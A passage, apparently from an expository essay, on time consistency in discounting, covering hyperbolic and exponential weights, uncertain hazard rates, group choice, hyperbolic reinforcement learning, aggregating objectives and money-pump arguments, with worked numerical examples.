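In the consistent rules, the current day k either does not appear in the formula or appears only as a common factor. For example, the geometric weight (1/2)^(t−k) equals 2^k × (1/2)^t, and 2^k is the same for every reward.

Summing rewards over an endless future can give an infinite total if the rewards are undiscounted or weighted hyperbolically. Lattimore and Hutter therefore apply these two rules only in environments where the expected rewards eventually die away. They note that not discounting has an advantage, because a modeller can then build any preference about timing into the rewards themselves, including preferences that a list of weights cannot express.

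The theorem also implies that an agent can use any list of weights and be time-consistent, as long as it fixes the list at the start and keeps it. Even hyperbolic weights work if the agent never restarts the list from the current day. Such an agent can even grow more patient with age. Lamont and colleagues discuss weights of the form 1/t^β, with β above 1. If β = 2, a reward on day 2 counts for a quarter as much as one on day 1, while a reward on day 11 counts for about 83% as much as one on day 10. The agent compares days 10 and 11 this way from the start, so it has no reason to change its plans when day 10 arrives. However, it has to keep track of its age, and it treats the same one-day delay differently at different ages.

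### A constant rate with changing tastes

Lattimore and Hutter let the discount weights vary while the rewards stay the same. Webb's working paper *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (2026) holds the discount function fixed and lets the utility function differ from one date to the next. Webb has in mind public bodies that apply a set schedule of discount rates while officials with different politics come and go, but the mathematics also fits one person whose tastes change.

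An agent whose ratings of outcomes change over time can discount exponentially at a constant rate and still abandon its plans. Suppose its daily discount factor is δ = 2/3, and on Monday it is choosing between a dinner on Tuesday, which it rates at 16, and a concert on Wednesday, which it rates at 30. Their discounted values are about 10.7 and 13.3, so it plans to skip the dinner. By Tuesday it rates the concert at only 20. The dinner is now worth 16 and the concert about 13.3, so it goes to the dinner.

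Webb asks what a constant discount rate means when tastes can shift like this. He considers how an agent compares stretches of time, such as whether it would rather have some improvement from 2030 to 2035 or from 2040 to 2050. Suppose today's official gives the two stretches equal weight. Webb proves that, given some basic axioms and a shared schedule of discount weights, the rate is constant exactly when later officials also give them equal weight, whatever each of them regards as an improvement. By his account, the United States accepts this principle because it recommends a constant 2% a year. The United Kingdom does not, because it uses 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for 31 to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that.

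He also shows that the utility function stays fixed only if the agent's preferences as a whole are time-invariant. A constant discount rate and a fixed utility function are therefore separate assumptions, and an argument for the first does not by itself support the second.

### What a small inconsistency costs

A computer that rounds off its weights will seldom satisfy the characterisation theorem exactly. A further theorem by Lattimore and Hutter limits how much an agent can lose in this way. They consider a naive agent, which at each step follows whatever plan then looks best, without expecting to change its mind. Its regret is the value of the best plan at the start minus the value of what it actually goes on to do, with both values calculated from its starting weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,

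regret ≤ ε + Δ(1, T) + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(T−1, T)

Here Δ(j, k) is the difference between the weights at ages j and k, summed over all rewards from the later age onwards. T is the time by which the remaining rewards under the original plan are worth at most ε, which can be as small as one likes.

Lattimore and Hutter omit the full proof for lack of space, but the idea is fairly intuitive. If no reward exceeds 1 and two lists of weights differ by Δ in total, the values they give any plan differ by at most Δ. So when the weights change slightly, the agent will switch only to a plan that was nearly as good by the old weights.

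Rescaling a list changes Δ, and therefore the bound, without changing what the agent does. For example, an exponential discounter with δ = 1/2 that gives each new day a weight of 1 has Δ(1, 2) = 1, yet it never regrets anything. To get a useful bound, one should first put the lists on a common scale.

The agent that takes the 16 is an example. On Monday its weights for Tuesday and Wednesday are 1/2 and 1/3. On Tuesday they are 1 and 1/2. Halving Tuesday's weights gives 1/2 and 1/4, so the two lists differ only in the weight for Wednesday, by 1/12. The largest reward is 30 instead of 1, so the bound is 30/12, or 2.5. The agent's actual regret is 2, because it gives up a reward worth 10 by Monday's weights for one worth 8. If the Wednesday payment were just under 32, the regret and the bound would both be close to 2.67.

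An agent that is only slightly hyperbolic therefore has little to regret. Manzini and Mariotti give the general hyperbolic formula as (1 + at)^(−b/a), which becomes 1/(1+t) when a and b are both 1. As a shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches the exponential e^(−bt), and the loss from time inconsistency shrinks too. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that rounding errors also do little harm, and neither does planning only a fixed number of steps ahead, provided that the number is large. But they also describe an agent with a short sliding horizon that puts off a reward forever.

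For the bound to be reassuring, the changes also have to be small in total, not just one at a time. In another of their examples, the agent always ignores the present step's reward and counts all later rewards equally until a fixed end date. Only one entry in its list changes from one step to the next. At every step it could begin collecting a steady income, but it prefers to begin at the following step, when the rate will be very slightly higher. It ends up with a single payment and loses almost everything its first plan would have earned.

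All these losses are measured by the agent's starting weights. By Tuesday's weights, the agent does better to take the 16 than to wait, because 30 on Wednesday is then worth only 15. If Lattimore and Hutter had measured regret from Tuesday, keeping to Monday's plan would have been the mistake, with a regret of 1.

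## Models in which uncertainty or group choice produces non-exponential discounting

The characterisation theorem applies to any set of discount weights, whatever the agent's reason for having them. An agent may give later rewards less weight because it might lose them, or because it acts for several people who disagree about how long to wait. In both cases its weights can be hyperbolic. Whether it abandons its plans depends on whether and how it changes the weights as time passes.

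### An unknown risk of losing the reward

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* introduces the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a future reward will be lost, as when a raider takes an animal's stored food or a debtor defaults on a loan. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the chance that the reward survives a delay of t is e^(−λt). An agent that doesn't mind waiting, and that values a risky reward at its expected utility, should multiply the reward by this chance, and so discounts exponentially with discount factor δ = e^(−λ).

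The agent may know that the risk is constant without knowing how large it is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out how it should then discount. It has to average the chance of survival over all the hazard rates it thinks possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are the most likely and the probability density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average is

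D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

which is hyperbolic discounting. If k is 1 per day, these are the weights of the agent that took the 16 on Tuesday.

The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time is probably safe. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses this to explain why people often violate stationarity. A stranger who promises a larger sum tomorrow may not come back, but a promise still good on day 365 will probably hold on day 366. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's assumptions leave no role for a dislike of waiting, so a larger k means more caution rather than more impatience.

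Now suppose that T days pass and the reward is still there. This is evidence that the hazard rate is low. By Bayes's rule, the agent should multiply its original density by e^(−λT), the chance of surviving that long at each rate. The result is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + T)), another exponential distribution, with the smaller mean

k′ = k/(1+kT)

The agent's new weight on a reward t days ahead is therefore

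1/(1+k′t) = (1+kT) × 1/(1+k(T+t))

The last factor is the weight the agent gave to the same date at the start. The factor in front of it is the same for every date, so the agent's ranking of dated outcomes never changes.

With k = 1, this agent plans on Monday to wait for the 30, just like the agent that later took the 16. If the promise is still good on Tuesday, k′ is 1/2 and the weight on Wednesday is 2/3. The payments are now worth 16 and 20, so the agent waits as planned. The agent that takes the 16 uses 1/(1+t) again on Tuesday, without updating its estimate of the risk. It can't defend this by saying that the risk changes every day. If each day had its own independent hazard rate, the chance of lasting two days would be 1/2 × 1/2, and the agent should have discounted exponentially from the start.

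Time consistency here doesn't depend on the exponential prior. Whatever the agent believes about the risk, surviving until T means dividing its original chance of lasting until each later date by the same number, the original chance of lasting until T.

But each new promise may carry its own unknown risk. Someone who receives an offer from a different stranger every week could apply the same hyperbolic curve to each new offer and still never reverse a choice about any of them.

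It is less clear that Sozou's model explains the impatience of real people. Suppose that someone chooses $100 today over $110 tomorrow purely out of caution, and that utility is roughly proportional to money over this range. Then k must be above 0.1 per day, so the person must believe they have less than a 25% chance of receiving a payment promised for 30 days from now. That is a low probability to assign to a promise from, say, a university laboratory.

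### Uncertainty about the right discount rate

The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same kind of averaging to public projects whose benefits lie centuries ahead. He argued that if we don't know which discount rate is right, we should average the discount factors the rates imply, not the rates themselves.

Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year. Over one year, averaging the factors is much like discounting at 4%. Over a hundred years the factors are about 0.37 and 0.0009, and their average, 0.18, corresponds to a constant rate of only 1.7%. As the horizon lengthens, the rate falls towards 1%, because at 7% the distant future counts for almost nothing and the average depends almost entirely on the lower rate. (Christian Gollier replied that averaging values at the end date, instead of at the start, gives a rate that *rises* with the horizon. He and Weitzman later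 published a joint resolution of the puzzle.)

Today the planner discounts the hundred-and-first year at about 1%. If it has learned nothing by then and recalculates, it will discount that year at about 4% and may cancel projects it had planned. Whether it should recalculate depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the rate depends on something the planner will learn over time, such as the return on investment, it can make a conditional plan and follow it. If the uncertainty reflects a disagreement about how much later people should count, the planner may learn nothing that settles it. The planner is then like a group whose members discount differently.

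### Two people with one plan

Suppose two people always share what they choose and enjoy it equally. One has a discount factor of 0.5 per period and the other 0.9, and the group averages their valuations. Its weights are 1 now, 0.7 at time 1 (the average of 0.5 and 0.9) and 0.53 at time 2 (the average of 0.25 and 0.81). If the group discounted exponentially, its weight at time 2 would be 0.49 (0.7 squared).

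At time 0, a payment of 10 at time 1 is worth 7 to the group and a payment of 13.5 at time 2 is worth about 7.16, so the group plans to wait for the larger payment. At time 1, if the two members again count equally, the payments are worth 10 and 9.45, so the group takes the 10.

Neither member has changed their mind, since the impatient one wanted the 10 all along and the patient one always wanted to wait. At time 0, waiting means a loss of 1.625 for the impatient member and a gain of 1.935 for the patient member. One period later, the impatient member's loss has doubled to 3.25, but the patient member's gain has risen only to 2.15.

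The group can avoid the reversal by carrying its original weights forward, multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. After one period the equal weights become 0.25 and 0.45, or about 36% and 64% of the total. The group's discount factor for the next period is then about 0.76, which makes the 13.5 worth about 10.2, so the group waits.

The arithmetic is the same as in Sozou's learning agent, which multiplies the probability of each hazard rate by the chance of surviving at that rate. But Sozou's agent must change its probabilities because its survival is evidence about the hazard rate. The group has no new evidence, so it has to decide whether the patient member's preferences should count for more at time 1 than at time 0.

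### Whether group choice has to be inconsistent

Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that averaging of this kind makes a group more impatient about near payments than about distant ones, as long as at least two members with different discount factors have some weight. If a large group of exponential discounters has discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's average weight on a payment at delay t is 1/(1+t), the same as the hyperbolic agent's weight on Monday.

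A group might try to keep its discounting exponential by averaging its members' discount factors and using the average. Jackson and Yariv show that such a group would sometimes reject a plan that every member prefers. In their example, one member cares only about the first day (δ = 0) and the other counts every day in full (δ = 1). With illustrative amounts, one plan might pay 10, 10 and 10 over three days and another 11, 4 and 16. Both members prefer the second plan, the first member because 11 is more than 10 and the other because the total of 31 is more than 30. But a group using the average, δ = 1/2, values the plans at 17.5 and 17 and picks the first.

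Their main theorem generalises this. If a smooth rule for combining preferences respects unanimity and is time-consistent in their sense, it must use one member's discount factor. If all members have different factors, that member is a dictator.

Majority voting can also make the group's preferences intransitive on a single day. If we add a third member with δ = 1/2 and a third plan that pays 12, 4, 13, one majority prefers 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10, another prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16, and a third prefers 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13. Economists treat transitivity as a minimal test of rationality, and the group fails it even though every member passes.

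Jackson and Yariv concluded that non-dictatorial groups with mixed discount factors must be time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem establishes something weaker. What Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is really stationarity, which amounts to time consistency only if the group is also time-invariant. Jackson and Yariv partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they observe that other economists define time consistency by whether an agent overturns its plans, and that the two definitions are similar when the agent evaluates its options in the same way every period. A group doesn't have to evaluate its options that way. Millner and Heal prove that a group which averages its members' valuations is time-consistent exactly when it carries its weights forward as above, and time-invariant exactly when it keeps them fixed. It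 can be both only if everyone with a say has the same discount factor.

An exponential discounter's preferences are both time-consistent and time-invariant, so the members' own preferences do not settle which property the group should keep. Millner and Heal argue from a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty. A planner gives them equal shares, and Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner would see two sisters with equal claims and take some of Bertha's savings for Ada. Most people would find this unfair. A time-consistent planner would leave the original division alone.

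The story is persuasive about private shares, but less so about a group that consumes everything together. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the impatient member's share of the influence over the group's choices falls from a half to about 0.3% after ten periods. Millner and Heal can reply that constant weights on lifetime utility, measured from the start, produce the same choices, and that at the start the impatient member cared very little about period ten. By period ten, though, that member cares about it a great deal. The reply works only if the earlier preference has authority over the later one, which is also what is in dispute for a single person.

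Millner and Heal think that time invariance can be the better description when the group's membership changes. In their example, a nation discovers oil, and the citizens alive at each date decide how much to extract. Past and future citizens have no vote, so each generation will probably weigh the preferences of its own patient and impatient citizens afresh, though Millner and Heal don't claim that it should.

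Two studies give some evidence about which kind of group exists. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose on behalf of others whose discount factors differed. Coloured tokens represented dates, and the "later" a token's colour, the less it was worth to an impatient person. A subject might choose between 105 blue tokens and 160 red ones, then between 105 red and 160 grey. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But no time passed between the choices and nobody had a plan to abandon. As Millner and Heal point out, the experiment is therefore evidence only against stationarity. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), which strongly rejected the hypothesis that households are both time-consistent and time-invariant, but found considerable support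 for a model in which households carry their members' weights forward.

The next table applies these results to four agents that each have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on Monday. Two of the agents are groups whose members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Weight on Wednesday, seen from Tuesday | Choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts 1/(1+t) every day | 1/2 | takes the 16 |
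| Faces an unknown constant risk and learns from survival | 2/3 | waits |
| Group that counts its members equally every day | 1/2 | takes the 16 |
| Group that carries its members' weights forward | 2/3 | waits |

Someone who measured only the Monday weights could not tell these agents apart. A hyperbolic curve alone therefore does not show that an agent will abandon its plans, let alone that it is irrational.

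### A program that discounts hyperbolically

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. It usually estimates the value of each action recursively, as the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next step (γ is this field's symbol for δ). This recursion requires the discount weights to fall by the same proportion every step, so it doesn't work for hyperbolic discounting.

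Fedus and colleagues got round this with the identity

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt)

For k = 1, this matches Jackson and Yariv's group, with every discount factor from 0 to 1 weighted equally. The program trains one neural network to estimate the action's value under each of a limited number of exponential discount factors, with a separate output for each. A weighted sum of these estimates approximates the action's value under hyperbolic discounting.

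They first tested the method in a small simulated world called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path number i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end, so larger rewards are much further away. Within each trial, the agent's risk of dying is the same at every step. The agent doesn't know this risk, which is drawn for each trial from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. As Sozou's result implies, the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 estimated the paths' values almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent.

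The hyperbolic agent's advantage shrank or disappeared when its assumptions about the risk were wrong. With k set to half its true value, its error was 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent's. When the researchers drew the risk from a uniform distribution, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the best exponential one. Even in the original test, an exponential agent with γ = 0.975 picked the right path, but it misjudged how much the other paths were worth.

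Pathworld can't reveal time inconsistency, because the agent makes only one decision. In a longer task, an agent that acts on these hyperbolic values applies the same discount curve afresh at every step, without learning from having survived so far. A simulation by Lamont and colleagues shows how much reward an agent can lose this way. At every step, the only time-inconsistent agent planned to take the small reward once more and then hold out for the large one. It collected 792 in 200 steps, while a far-sighted agent collected 33,000.

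Fedus and colleagues also tried their method on 19 Atari video games, with three runs of each. The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, the strong existing program it was built on, in 14 of them. To find out why, they trained another version that learned the same estimates but chose its actions using a single exponential discount factor. It did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning about many time horizons at once, which served as extra training for the network, rather than from acting on hyperbolic preferences. They had expected hyperbolic discounting to help only if the risk was uncertain and the agent had to trade near rewards against distant ones, and Atari games involve only a narrow kind of risk.

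### Objectives with different discount factors

Fedus and colleagues combined many valuations of the same rewards. An AI system may also have to combine different objectives, or serve several people, each with its own discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, introduces the problem with an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two valuations gives these totals:

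| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays, intending to work from the next step onwards. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same values, and plays again. It plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk and to be time-consistent. They must also be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. If the objectives can have different discount factors and each of them counts for something, no combination meets these conditions while its rewards depend only on the present state and action. (Researchers call such rewards Markovian.)

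The solution is to let the rewards depend on history. Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor at every step, which is Millner and Heal's rule for groups. After one round of play, the weights are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Playing once more before working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, and working forever is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work. The agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective. Its ranking stays fixed over time, but it behaves differently in two situations that are identical except for its past.

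Pitis doesn't recommend following this rule forever. A perfectly time-consistent agent always acts on the preferences it had at its first moment, and he objects that a generation should not be "stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". His compromise, historical discounting, mixes the carried-forward weights with the current ones at every step. A number η between 0 and 1 sets the proportion from the past.

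He tests it on a version of the work and play problem in which the agent gradually comes to value only occasional play. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, so the later preference has no effect. With η = 0, it follows its current preferences at each step, playing for five steps and then once every ten. This is worth 2.635 instead of 3.200 by the agent's preferences at the first step. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 steps, and then plays once every ten. That plan eventually follows the later preferences but is worth 3.198 by the first step's preferences, only 0.002 less than 3.200.

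## Exploitation arguments: what an agent loses when its preferences shift

Whether an agent loses by abandoning a plan depends on which day's weights we use. Exploitation arguments are meant to avoid this problem by identifying an outcome that the agent would count as a loss under every day's weights.

### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Suppose the agent that weights by 1/(1+t) holds a claim to 16 on Tuesday. On Monday a trader offers to replace it with a claim to 30 on Wednesday for a fee of 1. Fees and payments are both in units of utility, and the agent pays each fee immediately. On Monday the agent values the Tuesday claim at 8 and the Wednesday claim at 10, so it pays. On Tuesday the trader offers to reverse the swap for 0.5. The agent now values the Tuesday claim at 16 and the Wednesday claim at 15, so it pays again. It ends up with its original claim, having lost 1 on Monday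 and 0.5 on Tuesday.

Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates the classic kind with an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each of three swaps, and the academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The academic holds all three preferences at once, so the dean can repeat the swaps immediately. The agent in the Tuesday example has no such cycle on any one day and reverses its preference between the two payments only once, so the trader needs a new pair of payments for every round.

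### Three ways to plan

Whether the trader succeeds depends on how the agent plans. A naive agent picks the plan that now looks best without considering whether it will stick to it. Gustafsson takes this account of naive choice from the economists Robert Pollak and Peter Hammond. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do on Tuesday and chooses the best option on Monday given that prediction, as Strotz recommended for people who cannot bind themselves. A resolute agent makes the plan that looks best on Monday and carries it out on Tuesday, even though its preferences have changed. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, take the term "resolute" from Mark Machina and Edward McClennen.

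Suppose that each kind of agent knows on Monday about both offers.

| Agent | Monday's offer | Tuesday's offer | Result | Value seen from Monday, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | accepts | accepts | 16 on Tuesday, both fees paid | 6.75 |
| Sophisticated | refuses | has nothing to swap back | 16 on Tuesday, no fees | 8 |
| Resolute | accepts | refuses | 30 on Wednesday, one fee paid | 9 |

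The naive agent expects to refuse on Tuesday and end up with 9. The sophisticated agent knows that it would accept, which makes Monday's trade worth only 6.75, so it keeps its claim. The resolute agent does best by Monday's weights, but on Tuesday it must turn down 15.5 (the 16 minus the fee) for something it then values at 15.

This pump therefore works only on the naive agent. The sophisticated agent still doesn't get what it wants on Monday, which is to wait for the 30. If the trader made the swap irreversible, the agent would pay up to 2 in total for it, the difference between 10 and 8. A seller of such commitments could take almost all of this gain, but that would not be a money pump, because the agent would get something it prefers on Monday, even after paying. On Tuesday it would pay up to 1 to be released from the commitment. An agent that could rewrite its own program might be able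 to bind itself without a seller.

### A pump that foresight does not stop

The sophisticated agent escapes because refusing Monday's trade also avoids Tuesday's. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes a pump in which the second offer comes whether or not the agent accepts the first. His agent, Alice, expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday, which leaves her with 40 and 90. On Tuesday she values a unit on Thursday at only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday and ends up with 50 on each day.

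Ahmed notes that foresight does not help her. If she refuses Monday's trade, she will still accept Tuesday's and end up with 70 on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. On Monday, she values that outcome at 86 in Wednesday's units. If she accepts, she ends up with 50 on each day, which she values at 90. She therefore does better to accept, although she would have had 108 if she had made neither trade.

The same method works on the agent with weights 1/(1+t). Suppose it expects 30 units on each of Tuesday and Wednesday. On Monday, a trader offers it 28 more units on Wednesday in exchange for 18 of its Tuesday units. On Tuesday, the trader offers it 16 more units immediately in exchange for 30 of its Wednesday units.

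| Trades the agent makes | Tuesday | Wednesday | Value seen from Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 25.0 |
| Monday's only | 12 | 58 | 25.3 |
| Tuesday's only | 46 | 0 | 23.0 |
| Both | 28 | 28 | 23.3 |

A naive agent plans to make only Monday's trade but ends up making both. A sophisticated agent knows that it will accept Tuesday's trade regardless of what it does on Monday, so it has to choose between the last two rows, and it also makes both trades. Only the resolute agent gets the second row. On either day, the agent would rather have 30 and 30 than 28 and 28.

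Ahmed proves that he can build such a pump against any agent that is time-invariant but not stationary. He cannot build one against an agent that starts with hyperbolic weights and keeps them, because that agent is time-consistent. The argument therefore supports time consistency, not exponential discounting as such.

The pump also works on groups. If Jackson and Yariv's large group counts its members equally every day, it has the same weights and would make both trades, although every member would have been better off with neither. Ahmed draws a similar conclusion about a mind that averages a patient and an impatient system.

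The sophisticated agent accepts on Monday because it assumes, questionably, that it would accept on Tuesday even if it had refused on Monday. By its own reasoning, refusing on Monday would be a mistake, and an agent that had just made one mistake might be less sure about its next choice. If it expected to refuse both offers, it would expect 25 and would refuse on Monday. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) raises this objection to backward induction, the method of planning from the last choice to the first, and presents a new pump against cyclic preferences that does not need the assumption. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) also does without it, in an argument about people who like or dislike unknown probabilities.

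Neither argument is about preferences that change. In Ahmed's pump, though, the assumption seems fairly safe, because the agent has to predict only one further choice, in which it can simply take what it then prefers.

### Losing everything without a trader

An agent can also lose by delaying. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts rewards at the present step and the next one in full and ignores all later ones. At each step it can either wait or collect a single reward, after which it gets nothing more. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on.

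At the first step the agent decides to wait once and collect the 2/3. At the second step it would rather wait for the 3/4. It postpones again at every later step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 would wait until the third step and then collect, because it values 0.75 immediately more than 0.8 one step later, which it discounts to 0.72.

Lattimore and Hutter call this an example of the worst behaviour that time inconsistency can cause. The agent with weights 1/(1+t) is also inconsistent, but it would collect at the first step because it counts the next step's reward at only half its value. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, as the delaying agent does. Lattimore and Hutter observe that these programs seldom show serious inconsistency, and suppose this is because most strategic games do not reward delay in this way.

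The example shows that avoiding clever traders does not always protect an agent, because a task in which waiting always brings a slightly larger reward is enough to cause a loss.

### Planning as a game between successive selves

The delaying agent is naive, since it keeps expecting to collect at the next step. A sophisticated agent would predict its later choices, but it can't work backward from the last choice because this task doesn't have one. Lattimore and Hutter handle such cases by treating the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action and judges the resulting rewards by its own weights.

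Lattimore and Hutter look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no player would gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened before its turn. They prove that at least one such policy exists in any environment that meets their conditions, including endless ones. They do this by giving the game an artificial end, finding an equilibrium, and then moving the end ever further away.

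The delaying example has exactly two equilibria. In one, the agent collects at any odd-numbered step it reaches and waits at any even-numbered one, and in the other it does the opposite.

The odd-step policy is an equilibrium because no player gains by deviating from it. If the first player waited, the second would wait too, and the reward would come at the third step, which the first player doesn't care about, so it does better to take the 1/2. The second player, if the game got that far, would wait because it would expect the third to collect 3/4. The even-step policy works in the same way, except that the first player waits and the second collects 2/3.

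Either policy is much better than waiting forever, but the agent needs a way to settle on one. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player can choose, because it moves first, and that it would choose the even-step policy to get the 2/3. But the first player can only wait; it cannot make the second player collect. The second player then moves first in what remains of the game, and it prefers the odd-step policy, under which it waits and the third player collects 3/4. If every player chose this way, they would all wait, and the agent would again earn nothing.

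Sophistication therefore doesn't always determine what an agent should do, even if the agent knows exactly how its weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter write that the question of how players might choose an equilibrium is "surprisingly understudied", and they see it as another reason to give an agent time-consistent weights. A time-consistent agent doesn't have this problem, because all the equilibria are equally good by its own weights.

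### From exploitable to irrational

Callender doubts that exploitable preferences have to be irrational. To exploit an agent, a trader must know that the agent will change its mind, and at what prices. We seldom meet such traders, so an agent might reasonably assume it won't meet one. If it does, the right response may be to avoid trading with them. A hyperbolic discounter may also stay so close to exponential discounting that nobody offers it a trade that exploits the difference.

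Competition also gives some protection. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that nobody in a competitive market makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The result applies to people with time-separable preferences, meaning that what they consume at one time doesn't affect the value of what they consume at another.

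In the 30-and-30 example, the trader gives the agent about 1.56 Wednesday units for each Tuesday unit on Monday, but on Tuesday it demands about 1.88 to return each one. If a rival trades at 1.7 on both days, the agent can sell the rival 18 Tuesday units for 30.6 Wednesday units on Monday. When it changes its mind on Tuesday, it can buy the 18 back for the same 30.6, so it loses nothing.

Laibson and Yariv add that a monopolist could have exploited the same people. Trading costs also weaken the protection, because an agent that swaps back and forth pays them twice. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that a sure loss is then plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour. Ahmed mentions a possible real case, people who buy annual gym memberships and then use them too little, but the economists who studied these members suggest that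 overconfidence may explain their behaviour.

One of the doubts Callender borrows from the debate about beliefs seems weaker here. Some philosophers reply to arguments from sure loss that incoherent beliefs can also lead to a sure gain. A generous trader could similarly offer the agent 30 on Wednesday for 18 on Tuesday, and then 20 on Tuesday for 28 on Wednesday, which would leave it with 32 on each day. But an exponential discounter with δ = 2/3 would accept both offers too, so the agent's gain doesn't result from its inconsistency, as its loss in Ahmed's pump does.

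Gustafsson replies to several of these objections to money pumps. The argument requires only that the agent would pay, in some possible situation, for something it could have kept for free, even if such situations are rare. Gustafsson agrees that losing to someone who knows more than you need not show irrationality, so he requires the agent to know the whole set-up in advance. Ahmed's pump meets this requirement because it works on a sophisticated agent that knows both offers and can predict its own choices.

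Gustafsson also argues against the reply that an agent could refuse to pay for anything. If it prefers one thing to another, he argues, there should be something it would give up to get the better one, perhaps something very small and not necessarily money. A general reluctance to pay would not help against Ahmed's pump anyway, since the trader charges no fees. To escape, the agent would have to refuse Tuesday's trade, either by acting against its preferences on Tuesday or by binding itself beforehand. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a way out for the agents he discusses.

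These replies do not settle the case of changing preferences, because Gustafsson holds his agents' preferences constant. The academic prefers keeping the original contract for free to the final result, and has this preference while making every payment. In Ahmed's pump, the agent also prefers 30 and 30 to 28 and 28 on both days. Making both trades is not best by either day's preferences, but Monday's trade is best by Monday's preferences, given what will happen on Tuesday, and Tuesday's trade is best by Tuesday's.

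Suppose instead that two people share the 30 and 30, and one controls it on Monday and the other on Tuesday. They could make the same two trades and both regret the result. We would probably say they had failed to cooperate, not that either was irrational. Someone who thinks rationality concerns only an agent's present state of mind can say the same about one person on two days. Calling that person irrational assumes that one agent's choices on different days should be consistent with each other, even though two people's choices need not be.

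In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz is also cautious about inferring irrationality from exploitability. He describes a pump against cyclic preferences that foresight cannot stop, because the exploiter is persistent. He supports his caution by comparing this pump with a series of bets against someone whose present beliefs do not match the beliefs they expect to have later, which also needs a persistent exploiter. He notes that a resolute agent cannot be exploited.

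Ahmed says only that his pump gives us "a reason" to call such preferences irrational, and that they are certainly inefficient. This seems about right. An agent that foresees the pump has a good practical reason to bind itself or to learn to keep its plans, but it could have that reason even if it reasoned correctly on both days.

### The coherence debate in AI theory

AI theorists have used money pumps to argue that advanced systems will have utility functions. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. This person pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free, ending up with the original pizza and a penny poorer. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that avoids such self-defeating behaviour will act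 as if it had a consistent utility function.

The pizza eater, like Gustafsson's academic, has all three preferences at once, so the example shows preferences that are incoherent at a single time. The agent with weights 1/(1+t) would not trade around the pizza cycle on either day, but over two days it may pay to end up where it began.

One could extend Yudkowsky's argument to changing preferences by requiring an agent to avoid every sure loss over time, including the one from Ahmed's pump. But the extended argument supports only acting on one ranking, which a resolute agent does even though its preferences change. It also needs a reason why the agent must avoid sure losses in every possible situation, not just in those it is likely to meet.

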